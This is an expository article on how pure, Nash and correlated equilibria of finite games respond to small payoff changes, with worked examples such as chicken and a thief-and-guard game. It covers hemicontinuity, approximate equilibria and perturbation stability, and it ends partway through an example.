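# How Nash, correlated and pure equilibria respond to small changes in a game

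## Games, three kinds of equilibrium, and what continuity means

Game theory studies situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. Theorists describe such a situation by listing the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff from every possible outcome, a number representing how much the player values it. An equilibrium concept is a rule for predicting play from this description. It predicts ways of playing from which no player would gain by departing alone. In a pure equilibrium, the players do not randomise. In a Nash equilibrium, each may randomise independently of the others, and in a correlated equilibrium, their random choices may depend on one another. The continuity of an equilibrium concept concerns how its predictions change when the payoffs change slightly.

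The question matters because nobody observes payoffs exactly. An economist who models two competing firms has to estimate their profits or assume them. Feinstein (2020), in *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games*, points out that modellers often calibrate a game's parameters, such as the players' aversion to risk, from data, so errors in the estimates carry over to the equilibria. If the economist knows the firms' profits only to the nearest thousand dollars, many different games fit the evidence. If the equilibria of all those games lie close together, the rounding does no harm. But if the predicted equilibrium exists only when two of the profits are exactly equal, the prediction rests on a coincidence that no data could confirm. Pauly (2009), in *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?*, includes this limit in the mathematics by representing a payoff as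 an endless list of approximations, the i-th of them within $2^{-i}$ of the true value, which is equivalent to what repeated physical measurements would supply. If two payoffs differ, finitely many approximations are enough to establish it, but no finite number can establish that two payoffs are equal.

### A game as a table of numbers

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as one with finitely many players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a function for each player that assigns a real number to every combination of actions. A two-player game can be written as a single table. The table below, for a game called chicken, comes from *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987).

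| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

One player picks the row and the other picks the column at the same time, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first. The players are like two drivers on a collision course, where Top and Left mean swerving and Bottom and Right mean driving straight on. A driver gets the highest payoff by driving straight on while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both get 0.

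An action profile $a$ consists of one action for each player. Write $u_i(a)$ for player $i$'s payoff at that profile, and $(b_i, a_{-i})$ for the profile in which player $i$ switches to action $b_i$ while everyone else stays put. A pure equilibrium is a profile $a$ such that

$$u_i(a) \ge u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } b_i.$$

Chicken has two pure equilibria, (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left). The profile (Top, Left) is not an equilibrium, because either player would get 7 instead of 6 by switching.

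Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so at every profile the loser wants to switch. The game does have an equilibrium if players can randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and players who use mixed strategies compare expected payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of independent mixed strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such a profile "self-countering", and his 1951 paper contains a proof that every finite game has at least one.

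Chicken has a third Nash equilibrium besides the two pure ones. If the column player chooses Left with probability $q$, the row player expects $6q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 4q$ from Top and $7q$ from Bottom. These payoffs are equal when $q = 2/3$. Since the game is symmetric, neither player can gain by changing strategy when the row player chooses Top and the column player chooses Left, each with probability 2/3. Each player then expects a payoff of 4⅔.

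Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 by dropping the requirement of independence. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, explain the idea with a mediator, who draws an action profile from a probability distribution $p$ and privately recommends to each player that player's own part of it. The players know $p$ but not each other's recommendations. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey, which comes down to a list of linear inequalities:

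$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and all actions } a_i, b_i.$$

Each inequality compares obeying the recommendation $a_i$ with playing $b_i$ instead, weighted by how likely the others' actions are when the mediator recommends $a_i$. For chicken there are four of them. Writing $p_{TL}$ for the probability of (Top, Left) and so on, they reduce to

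$$2p_{TR} \ge p_{TL}, \quad p_{BL} \ge 2p_{BR}, \quad 2p_{BL} \ge p_{TL}, \quad p_{TR} \ge 2p_{BR}.$$

Aumann's example puts probability 1/3 on each cell except (Bottom, Right). A row player who hears "Top" thinks Left and Right are equally likely, so expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from switching. A row player who hears "Bottom" knows that the column player heard "Left", so gets 7 from obeying and 6 from switching. The column player faces the same incentives, and each player expects 5 before hearing a recommendation.

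Because the inequalities are linear in $p$, any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. The set of correlated equilibria is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. In *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022) studied a version of chicken in which traffic lights act as the mediator and each driver loses 99 in a crash. They found that its polytope has five corners, three of which are the Nash equilibria. Aumann's table gives a polytope of the same kind. Its two corners that are not Nash equilibria put probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) and (0, 2/5, 2/5, 1/5) on the cells, listed along the top row and then the bottom.

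Every pure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player gives one action probability 1. A player who can't gain by switching to another action can't gain by switching to a mixed strategy either, since a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs from its actions. Multiplying the players' probabilities in a Nash equilibrium gives a correlated equilibrium. Under this product distribution, a recommendation carries no information about what the others will do, so each player faces the same choice as in the Nash equilibrium. *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games* (Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal, 2026) defines a Nash equilibrium as a tuple of mixed strategies whose product is a correlated equilibrium. In chicken, the mixed equilibrium gives the distribution (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), which satisfies all four correlated equilibrium inequalities with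 equality.

A correlated equilibrium can give players a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium. In chicken, the two expected payoffs sum to 10 under Aumann's distribution but to at most 9⅓ in any Nash equilibrium, so no lottery over the Nash equilibria can reach 10 either.

### Support, best responses and strictness

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions to which it assigns positive probability. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. Nash observed that a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every action in every player's support is a best response. A player may also have best responses outside the support, and these matter a good deal for stability.

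A Nash equilibrium is quasi-strict when every action a player does not use is strictly worse for that player than the actions they use. Harsanyi introduced the idea in 1973 under the name "quasi-strong", according to *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016). An equilibrium is strict when every deviation makes the deviator worse off, so each player has exactly one best response. A strict equilibrium must therefore be pure, because if a player mixed between actions, each of those actions would be a best response (*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, 2026). Every strict equilibrium is quasi-strict, and a quasi-strict equilibrium is also strict if it is pure.

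In chicken, both pure equilibria are strict. At (Top, Right), the row player would lose 2 by switching and the column player would lose 1. The mixed equilibrium is quasi-strict because each player uses both actions, but it is not strict.

Nash's 1951 paper also contains a game with an equilibrium that is neither strict nor quasi-strict. Both players get 1 if they choose $(a, \alpha)$, and both get 0 otherwise. The profile $(b, \beta)$ is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by deviating alone. It is not quasi-strict, and so not strict, because $a$ is also a best response to $\beta$ but the first player never plays it. Nash called this equilibrium "an example of instability". The other equilibrium, $(a, \alpha)$, is strict. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) gives a proof that every two-player finite game has at least one quasi-strict Nash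 equilibrium.

Correlated equilibria can also be strict, meaning that for every action the mediator recommends with positive probability, obeying is strictly better than playing any other action. Aumann's distribution, which puts probability one third on each of three action profiles, is strict in this sense even though it is random.

### How far apart two games are

Once the players and actions are fixed, a game is nothing but its list of payoffs. Chicken is a point in eight-dimensional space. The distance between two games $G$ and $G'$ with the same players and actions is the largest difference between corresponding payoffs:

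$$\lVert G - G' \rVert = \max_{i,\,a} \, \lvert u_i(a) - u'_i(a) \rvert.$$

Two games are $d$-close if this distance is at most $d$. If a new estimate raises the row player's 6 in chicken to 6.01 and lowers the column player's 7 to 6.98, the old and new games are 0.02-close. The distance between two equilibria is defined the same way, with probabilities in place of payoffs.

Whether a given value of $d$ is small depends on the unit in which payoffs are measured. Brandenburg and colleagues show that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the correlated equilibria unchanged, so the same holds for the Nash equilibria. Restating a game in cents instead of dollars therefore multiplies all distances by 100 without changing the equilibria. Continuity does not depend on the unit because it concerns what happens as $d$ shrinks to zero.

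### Continuity when there are many equilibria

For an ordinary function, continuity means that a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. But a game can have many equilibria. Chicken has three Nash equilibria and infinitely many correlated ones, and a game close to it could in principle have more or fewer. To ask whether an equilibrium moves only a little, we must first specify which equilibrium of the new game corresponds to it. It is therefore natural to study the equilibrium correspondence, the rule $E$ that assigns to each game $G$ the set $E(G)$ of all its equilibria. Each of the three equilibrium concepts has its own correspondence.

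A set can change abruptly by gaining points or by losing them, so continuity splits into two halves. Upper hemicontinuity at a game $G$ means that every equilibrium of a sufficiently close game lies near some equilibrium of $G$, so that none appears from nowhere. Lower hemicontinuity at $G$ means that every equilibrium of $G$ has equilibria of all sufficiently close games near it, so that none vanishes. (Feinstein describes the same two properties while moving towards $G$ and not away from it, and there the words "appears" and "disappears" trade places.)

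Wilkins (2024), in *Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria*, gives the general definitions for a correspondence $\Phi$ that assigns a set $\Phi(x)$ to each point $x$. They use open sets, which contain a little room around each of their points. $\Phi$ is upper hemicontinuous at $x_0$ if

$$\text{for every open } V \supseteq \Phi(x_0) \text{ there is } \delta > 0 \text{ such that } |x - x_0| < \delta \text{ implies } \Phi(x) \subseteq V,$$

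and lower hemicontinuous at $x_0$ if

$$\text{for every open } V \text{ that meets } \Phi(x_0) \text{ there is } \delta > 0 \text{ such that } |x - x_0| < \delta \text{ implies that } \Phi(x) \text{ meets } V.$$

Two examples from Wilkins show that neither upper nor lower hemicontinuity implies the other. First, let $F(x)$ be the interval [1, 2] when $x < 0$ and the longer interval [0, 3] when $x \ge 0$. Then $F$ is upper hemicontinuous at zero because $F(0)$ contains every nearby $F(x)$. It is not lower hemicontinuous there, because 0.25 belongs to $F(0)$ but the nearest point of $F(x)$ is 1 for every negative $x$. Second, let $G(x) = [1, 2]$ when $x \le 0$ and $G(x) = [0, 3]$ when $x > 0$. Then $G$ is lower hemicontinuous at zero because every nearby $G(x)$ contains $G(0)$. Upper hemicontinuity fails because $G(x)$ includes 0.25 for every positive $x$, while the nearest point of $G(0)$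 is 1.

The size of a game's equilibrium set doesn't determine whether the set changes continuously with the game. Every game has at least as many correlated equilibria as Nash equilibria. After a small change to the game, a new correlated equilibrium therefore has more original equilibria it could be near, but there are also more original equilibria that could disappear.

For games, both properties are often easier to check with sequences. Take games $G_1, G_2, \dots$ whose distance from $G$ goes to zero. Upper hemicontinuity at $G$ means that whenever equilibria $s_k$ of $G_k$ converge to some $s$, that limit is an equilibrium of $G$. Lower hemicontinuity means that for every equilibrium $s$ of $G$ there are equilibria $s_k$ of $G_k$, for all large $k$, that converge to $s$. The sequence version of upper hemicontinuity is equivalent to the open-set version only because probabilities lie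 between 0 and 1. Wilkins's example of what can go wrong without such bounds is the function equal to $1/x$ for positive $x$ and 0 elsewhere. It passes the sequence test at zero because its values do not converge as $x$ approaches zero from the right, but it is not continuous there.

Someone who wants a single prediction for each game needs a selection, which is a rule $f$ with $f(G) \in E(G)$ for every $G$. Pauly treats the task of finding an equilibrium as the collection of all such rules. A selection is continuous if $f(G)$ changes only slightly when $G$ changes slightly. A continuous selection can exist even where hemicontinuity fails. For example, the constant rule $f(x) = 1.5$ is a continuous selection from both of Wilkins's correspondences.

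An upper hemicontinuous correspondence may have no continuous selection. Let $H(x)$ be {0} for negative $x$, the whole interval [0, 1] at $x = 0$, and {1} for positive $x$. $H$ is upper hemicontinuous everywhere, but any selection equals 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so it must jump at zero, whatever value it takes there. This correspondence arises in a simple decision problem where one person chooses between an action with payoff 0 and an action with payoff $x$. $H(x)$ is the set of optimal probabilities for the action with payoff $x$.

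## What every small change preserves

The pure, Nash and correlated equilibrium correspondences are upper hemicontinuous at every finite game. This is because each type of equilibrium is defined by weak inequalities between quantities that vary continuously with payoffs and probabilities, and a weak inequality that holds along a convergent sequence also holds at the limit.

For Nash equilibrium, take games $G_k$ that converge to $G$, with payoff functions $u_i^k$, and let $s_k$ be a Nash equilibrium of $G_k$. Suppose the profiles $s_k$ converge to $s$. For every player $i$, every action $b_i$ and every $k$,

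$$u_i^k(s_k) \ge u_i^k(b_i, s_{k,-i}).$$

To compute an expected payoff, we multiply the payoff from each action profile by the probabilities of the actions in that profile, then add the results. Sums and products are continuous, so the left side converges to $u_i(s)$ and the right side to $u_i(b_i, s_{-i})$. So $u_i(s) \ge u_i(b_i, s_{-i})$, and $s$ is a Nash equilibrium of $G$.

The same argument works for correlated equilibrium, because the obedience inequalities are also sums of probabilities times payoffs. Pure equilibrium is easier still, because there are only finitely many action profiles. A convergent sequence of them is eventually constant, so only the payoffs have to converge. If some player can gain $g > 0$ by switching at a profile, that profile is not an equilibrium of any game closer than $g/2$. In chicken, each driver would gain 1 by leaving (Top, Left), where both swerve,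 so some payoff must change by at least 1/2 before that profile becomes an equilibrium.

When a game has only one Nash equilibrium, upper hemicontinuity implies full continuity at that game. Every nearby game has at least one Nash equilibrium, and upper hemicontinuity ensures that all of them are close to the original one. (Feinstein describes continuity as standard when the equilibrium is always unique and the strategy spaces are compact.) This argument fails for pure equilibria because a nearby game may have no pure equilibrium.

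### How much a player can gain after the payoffs change

Upper hemicontinuity does not specify how small a change in the game must be to keep the new equilibria near the old ones. Approximate equilibrium, a weaker notion, gives a bound that holds in every game. A strategy profile is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium if no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone.

Let $s$ be a Nash equilibrium of $G$, and let $G'$ be a $d$-close game with payoffs $u'_i$. For every player $i$ and action $b_i$,

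$$\begin{aligned}
u'_i(b_i, s_{-i}) &\le u_i(b_i, s_{-i}) + d \\
&\le u_i(s) + d \\
&\le u'_i(s) + 2d.
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines hold because an expected payoff is an average of entries in the payoff table, and no entry moves by more than $d$. The second line holds because $s$ is an equilibrium of $G$. So $s$ is a $2d$-approximate equilibrium of $G'$. No smaller multiple of $d$ works in general. If a player is indifferent between two actions, lowering the payoff of the one in use by $d$ and raising that of the other by $d$ lets the player gain exactly $2d$ by switching.

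If $s$ is only an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of $G$, the second line has an extra $\varepsilon$ and the bound becomes $2d + \varepsilon$. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) applies this bound in both directions between a true game and an estimate of it. If an analyst knows every payoff to within $d$ and lists all the $2d$-approximate equilibria of the estimated game, the list contains every equilibrium of the true game, and everything on it is at worst a $4d$-approximate equilibrium of that game.

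The actual gain from deviating is often far below the bound. Suppose the row player's 6 in chicken rises to 6.01 and the column player's 7 falls to 6.98. At the old mixed equilibrium, where each player swerves with probability 2/3, the row player could now gain about 0.002 by deviating and the column player about 0.004, compared with a bound of 0.04.

For correlated equilibrium, a change of at most $d$ in each payoff changes each difference $u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})$ by at most $2d$. If $p$ is a correlated equilibrium of $G$, then in $G'$

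$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u'_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u'_i(b_i, a_{-i})\bigr] \ge -2d \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The sum on the right is the probability that the mediator recommends $a_i$. Dividing by it shows that a player who has just heard a recommendation gains at most $2d$ by disobeying. Averaging over recommendations gives the same bound for a player who plans in advance how to disobey each one. With this much slack, one can choose an approximate correlated equilibrium that varies continuously with the payoffs.

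Approximate equilibria can also exist where exact ones don't. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, but if the stakes are tiny, every pure profile is an approximate equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025) prove in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibrium* that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the share of games with a pure $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of players grows.

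### The value of a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single matrix $A$ of payments from the column player to the row player describes the game. The game's value $v(A)$ is the largest expected payment that the row player can guarantee with a mixed strategy, and it is the row player's expected payment in every Nash equilibrium.

The value moves by at most $d$ when the payoffs do. *Brouwer’s Fixed Point Theorem is Unstable* (2009) gives a short proof. Let $x$ be a strategy that guarantees $v(A)$ in game $A$, and let $B$ be a $d$-close game. Against any column, $x$ earns at most $d$ less in $B$ than in $A$, so it guarantees at least $v(A) - d$, and therefore $v(B) \ge v(A) - d$. Swapping the two games gives $v(A) \ge v(B) - d$. (The post has a strict inequality, which is slightly too strong, since adding $d$ to every payment raises the value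 by exactly $d$.)

A small change in the payoffs can change the optimal strategies much more than the value. Suppose the row player gets $d > 0$ in every column of the top row and 0 in every column of the bottom row. The row player's only optimal strategy is Top. If the two rows of payoffs are swapped, each entry changes by $d$ and the value stays at $d$, but the only optimal strategy is now Bottom.

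Outside zero-sum games, equilibrium payoffs can jump too. Here is the post's example, with its small parameter set to 0.01.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0.005, 1 |

Top is better than Bottom for the row player in both columns, so the only Nash equilibrium is (Top, Left), with payoffs 1.01 and 0.01. Lowering the row player's two payoffs from Top to 0.99 and 0, a change of at most 0.02, makes Bottom better in both columns. The only equilibrium is then (Bottom, Right), with payoffs 0.005 and 1. This doesn't contradict upper hemicontinuity, because each game's unique equilibrium stays the same under payoff changes below 0.0025.

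### Almost an equilibrium and near an equilibrium

After the change, (Top, Left) is still a 0.01-approximate equilibrium, well within the bound of 0.04, but the players use neither Top nor Left in the exact equilibrium. So a profile can be almost an equilibrium, in that no player can gain much by deviating, without being near an exact one.

*Nash Equilibrium for Sparse Games* (2009) compares this to solving $f(x) = 0$. A number that makes $f(x)$ tiny need not be close to a root, because the curve may come near the axis and turn back before reaching it. Following the computer scientist Constantinos Daskalakis, the post also gives the usual reason for preferring the weaker notion, which is that players can easily check whether their own actions are approximately optimal.

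But an approximate equilibrium can give us almost no information about the game. Suppose two players have 1,000 actions each, all payoffs are 0 or 1, and each player's payoff table has at most ten 1s in any row or column. If both players choose uniformly at random, every action has an expected payoff of at most 0.01, so this is a 0.01-approximate equilibrium wherever the 1s are.

Any point near an equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium, because expected payoffs change only slightly when the probabilities do. Conversely, in any fixed game and for any distance $\delta > 0$, every approximate equilibrium lies within $\delta$ of an exact one once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Otherwise, for some $\delta$, there would be approximate equilibria with $\varepsilon$ shrinking to zero, all at least $\delta$ away from every exact equilibrium. Some subsequence would converge, and by the weak-inequality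 argument its limit would be an exact equilibrium, contradicting that separation.

But the required $\varepsilon$ depends on the game and can be extremely small. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) shows how to build games whose equilibrium probabilities carry out arithmetic. Squaring 1/2 $n$ times gives $1/2^{2^n}$, so a game of moderate size can have a unique equilibrium in which one player's first two actions differ in probability by about that amount. The paper then adds a player who receives 1 for matching whichever of those two actions the first player takes, and whose choice affects nobody else. In the exact equilibrium, the added player picks the likelier action with certainty. Picking the other one with certainty barely lowers the added player's expected payoff, so the result is an approximate equilibrium with a tiny $\varepsilon$,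 even though one probability is 1 where it should be 0. For $n = 50$, writing out that $\varepsilon$ would take about $10^{15}$ binary digits.

They prove that a gap of almost 1 can occur with three players but not with two. In a two-player game, for every $\delta$ there is an $\varepsilon$ such that every $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium lies within $\delta$ of an exact one, and the number of digits in $\varepsilon$ grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the number of digits in $\delta$. This $\varepsilon$ can still be very small, as in the game with (Top, Left).

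The same distinction separates two computational problems. Finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium is complete for PPAD, which means it is as hard as any problem in that class. PPAD consists of search problems that can be solved by following a path, possibly exponentially long, from a known starting point to another end. By the $2d$ bound, finitely many digits of the payoffs are enough to find an approximate equilibrium. Finding a point near an exact equilibrium is apparently much harder when there are three or more players. Etessami and Yannakakis show that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers exceeds a given integer. This remains true for games with a unique equilibrium, and even if the task is only to estimate one probability to within some constant below 1/2.

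When Etessami and Yannakakis wrote, researchers had been trying since the 1970s to learn whether the square-root problem is even in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Mistaking approximate equilibria for approximations of equilibria could therefore lead to an invalid proof that it is. For three or more players, Etessami and Yannakakis place the harder task in a separate class, FIXP, which consists of fixed-point problems for functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum.

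### Games in which the two notions agree

Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues point out in *On Nash-equilibria of approximation-stable games* that an approximate equilibrium far from every exact one is a problem for prediction. They study games whose approximate equilibria all lie close to a single exact equilibrium. This condition rules out most familiar games, which have several equilibria far apart. Balcan and Braverman (2017) use a looser condition in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games*. A two-player game is $(d, \Delta)$-perturbation-stable if every Nash equilibrium of every $d$-close game lies within $\Delta$ of some Nash equilibrium of the original. This is a quantitative form of upper hemicontinuity. They measure the distance between two mixed strategies by the total probability that must be shifted to turn one into the other, so it is at most 1.

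In a well-supported $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability earns within $\varepsilon$ of that player's best response. This is stricter than an ordinary approximate equilibrium, in which a player may use a bad action as long as they use it rarely. Balcan and Braverman prove, as their main equivalence, that a game is $(d, \Delta)$-perturbation-stable exactly when every well-supported $2d$-approximate equilibrium lies within $\Delta$ of an exact one.

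The well-supported $2d$-approximate equilibria of a game are exactly the Nash equilibria of all the games within $d$ of it. Applying the $2d$ bound to each action in use shows that every Nash equilibrium of a game within $d$ is a well-supported $2d$-approximate equilibrium of the original. Conversely, given a well-supported $2d$-approximate equilibrium, let $M$ be the row player's best available payoff against the column player's strategy. Every row in use earns between $M - 2d$ and $M$, so adding a suitable constant between $-d$ and $d$ to the payoffs in each of these rows makes them all earn $M - d$. Subtracting $d$ from every unused row leaves it earning at most $M - d$. After the same adjustment for the column player, the profile is an exact equilibrium of a game within $d$ of the original.

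The stricter definition makes a real difference. In one of their examples, each player's second action pays 0.1 less than the first, whatever the other player does. Using both actions equally often costs a player 0.05, so this is a 0.05-approximate equilibrium at distance 1/2 from the only exact one. Yet no payoff change below 0.05 moves the exact equilibrium at all. A distant approximate equilibrium is therefore not in itself a sign that errors in the payoffs matter. (The two kinds can be converted: *Computing Nash Equilibria* gives a fast way to turn an $\varepsilon^2/(8n)$-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with $n$ actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1 into a well-supported $\varepsilon$-approximate one.)

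Perturbation-stable games can have many equilibria. In an example from Balcan and Braverman, two people each choose between staying home and going to one of several meeting places. Staying home gives a payoff of 1/2, and going to a meeting place gives 1 if the other person is there and 0 if not. With $n$ actions each, there are $n$ pure equilibria and $n(n-1)/2$ mixed ones, and for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/6, each well-supported $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium lies within $2\varepsilon$ of one of them. Zero-sum games can be unstable, even though small changes in their payoffs change their values only slightly.

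Stability also helps with computation. If equilibria move at most roughly in proportion to the payoff change, Balcan and Braverman's algorithm finds accurate approximate equilibria much faster than any known method for general games. Its output lies near an exact equilibrium of the true game even if the payoffs it is given are slightly wrong. When equilibria can move by about $d^{1/4}$, the problem is essentially as hard as for general games.

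Nash's "example of instability" shows that perturbation stability does not guarantee lower hemicontinuity. In this game, both players get 1 at $(a, \alpha)$ and 0 everywhere else. Every well-supported $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon < 1$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $(a, \alpha)$ or $(b, \beta)$, so the game is $(d, 2d)$-perturbation-stable for every $d$ below 1/2. But raising the first player's payoff at $(a, \beta)$ by any amount leaves no equilibrium at or near $(b, \beta)$.

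### Approximate equilibria of perturbed games

The profile $(b, \beta)$ is no longer an exact equilibrium, but it is still an approximate one. The $2d$ bound guarantees the same for every equilibrium of any finite game. If games $G_k$ converge to $G$, an equilibrium of $G$ is an $\varepsilon_k$-equilibrium of each $G_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks to zero.

Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, prove a much more general version for Bayesian games, in which players have private information and beliefs about what the others know. For any equilibrium of such a game and any sequence of perturbed games, some sequence of approximate equilibria of the perturbed games converges to it. In these approximate equilibria, no player can gain much by changing strategy, on average, before anyone receives their private information. *Can we use epsilon equilibrium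 as a refinement tool?* explains that a player may still do badly after receiving certain information, provided that receiving it becomes very unlikely. If the beliefs in the perturbed games converge strongly enough, almost every player is close to a best response even after learning their private information.

Feinstein has a similar result for games with infinitely many strategies, and an example that shows why exact equilibria are not enough. Two players choose numbers $y_1$ and $y_2$ between 0 and 1. The first player's best response is $xy_2$, capped at 1, and the second player's is $y_1$. When $x = 1$, any pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. When $x$ is slightly above 1, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria. But at $x = 1.01$, the first player could gain only 0.000025 by leaving (1/2, 1/2), so that pair is still an approximate equilibrium. The approximate equilibria of nearby games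 recover the whole set of equilibria at $x = 1$.

Many theorists choose among a game's equilibria by perturbing the game and keeping only those that are limits of equilibria of the perturbed games. Jackson and colleagues conclude that this selection depends on assuming that any payoff differences players overlook are even smaller than the perturbations. Selten's trembling-hand perfection (1975), for instance, supposes that players occasionally choose an action by mistake. In Nash's example, if the second player plays $\alpha$ by mistake with probability $\eta$, the first player gets $\eta$ from $a$ and nothing from $b$, so the test discards $(b, \beta)$. But if the first player ignores gains as small as $\eta$, that player has no reason to leave $b$, and $(b, \beta)$ passes.

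## How pure and Nash equilibria disappear and jump

An equilibrium can disappear even in a one-player game where the player chooses between an action that pays 0 and an action that pays $d$. Both actions are equilibria at $d = 0$, but the action that pays 0 is no longer one at $d = 0.001$, and the action that pays $d$ is no longer one at $d = -0.001$. Every selection therefore jumps at $d = 0$. Pauly notes that finding a pure, a Nash or a correlated equilibrium is the same task in a one-player game, since even a correlated equilibrium can only put probability on actions with the highest payoff. So all three concepts fail to be lower hemicontinuous at $d = 0$.

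This jump barely affects the player's payoff. The best available payoff is the larger of 0 and $d$, which varies continuously, and a player who picks the wrong action loses only $|d|$. But in a two-player game, that choice can greatly affect the other player's payoff.

### A thief and a guard

Suppose a thief chooses whether to rob a vault or a shed, while a guard chooses which of the two to watch. The guard gets 1 for catching the thief in either place. The thief gets 0 if caught, and otherwise gets 1 for robbing the vault or $d$ for robbing the shed. The value of $d$ is negative if the shed's contents are worth less than the trouble of breaking in.

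| | L (watch the vault) | R (watch the shed) |
|---|---|---|
| T (rob the vault) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B (rob the shed) | $d$, 0 | 0, 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the thief chooses T and $q$ the probability that the guard chooses L. The thief's expected payoff is $1 - q$ from T and $dq$ from B. The guard's expected payoff is $p$ from L and $1 - p$ from R.

When $d < 0$, T is better for the thief whatever the guard does. The guard therefore watches the vault, and the only equilibrium is (T, L), which is strict.

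When $d = 0$, robbing the vault (T) is still better for the thief if there is any chance that the guard is at the shed. But if the thief always robs the vault, the guard should never be at the shed. So in equilibrium the guard always watches the vault, and the thief gets 0 from either target. The thief can then choose T with any probability from 1/2 to 1, the range that keeps the guard at the vault.

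When $d > 0$, no pure profile is an equilibrium. At (T, L) the thief gains $d$ by switching to the shed. The guard then gains by following, the thief by returning to the vault, and the guard by following again. Both players must therefore randomise in equilibrium. The guard is indifferent when $p = 1 - p$, so $p = 1/2$. The thief is indifferent when $1 - q = dq$, so $q = 1/(1+d)$.

| | $d < 0$ | $d = 0$ | $d > 0$ |
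|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of T | 1 | anything from 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Probability of L | 1 | 1 | $1/(1+d)$ |
| Thief's payoff | 0 | 0 | $d/(1+d)$ |
| Guard's payoff | 1 | anything from 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 |

If the shed's value rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the guard's expected payoff falls from 1 to 1/2, although none of the guard's own payoffs has changed. The thief, whose payoff did change, gains less than 0.01. The guard's behaviour hardly changes, since at $d = 0.01$ the guard still watches the vault 99% of the time.

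The thief's behaviour jumps because in a mixed equilibrium each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent. The guard's payoffs do not involve $d$, so the thief must rob the shed half the time for every positive $d$, even though the thief gains less from the shed as $d$ shrinks.

As $d$ approaches zero from below, the equilibria stay at $p = 1$. As $d$ approaches zero from above, they converge to $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1$. Both limits are equilibria of the game at $d = 0$, as upper hemicontinuity requires. Lower hemicontinuity fails at every equilibrium of that game. (T, L) has no equilibrium near it when $d$ is slightly positive, and the equilibrium with $p = 1/2$ has none near it when $d$ is slightly negative. The equilibria between these two have none near them in either case. Any rule that selects one equilibrium for each $d$ must therefore jump at zero.

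A game can gain a whole segment of equilibria at a single parameter value and still have a continuous selection. In Feinstein's game, every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium at $x = 1$, but (0, 0) is an equilibrium for every $x$, so always selecting (0, 0) gives a continuous selection.

The profile (T, L) remains an approximate equilibrium when $d$ is slightly positive, so an analyst who expects the thief to ignore tiny gains would still predict it.

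### Which pure equilibria survive

At a strict equilibrium, let $m$ be the smallest loss that any player would suffer by deviating. If every payoff changes by less than $m/2$, each difference between two payoffs changes by less than $m$, so every deviation still makes the deviator worse off and the same strategies remain an equilibrium. In chicken, the smallest loss at (Top, Right) is 1, so it remains an equilibrium if every payoff changes by less than 1/2.

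If a pure equilibrium is not strict, some player has another equally good action. Raising the payoff from that action by any amount makes the player want to switch. So a pure equilibrium survives all sufficiently small payoff changes exactly when it is strict.

A single game can have many pure equilibria that depend on ties. Lehrer, Solan and Viossat construct a family of such games in *Equilibrium payoffs of finite games* (2011). Here is one with three actions for each player.

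| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

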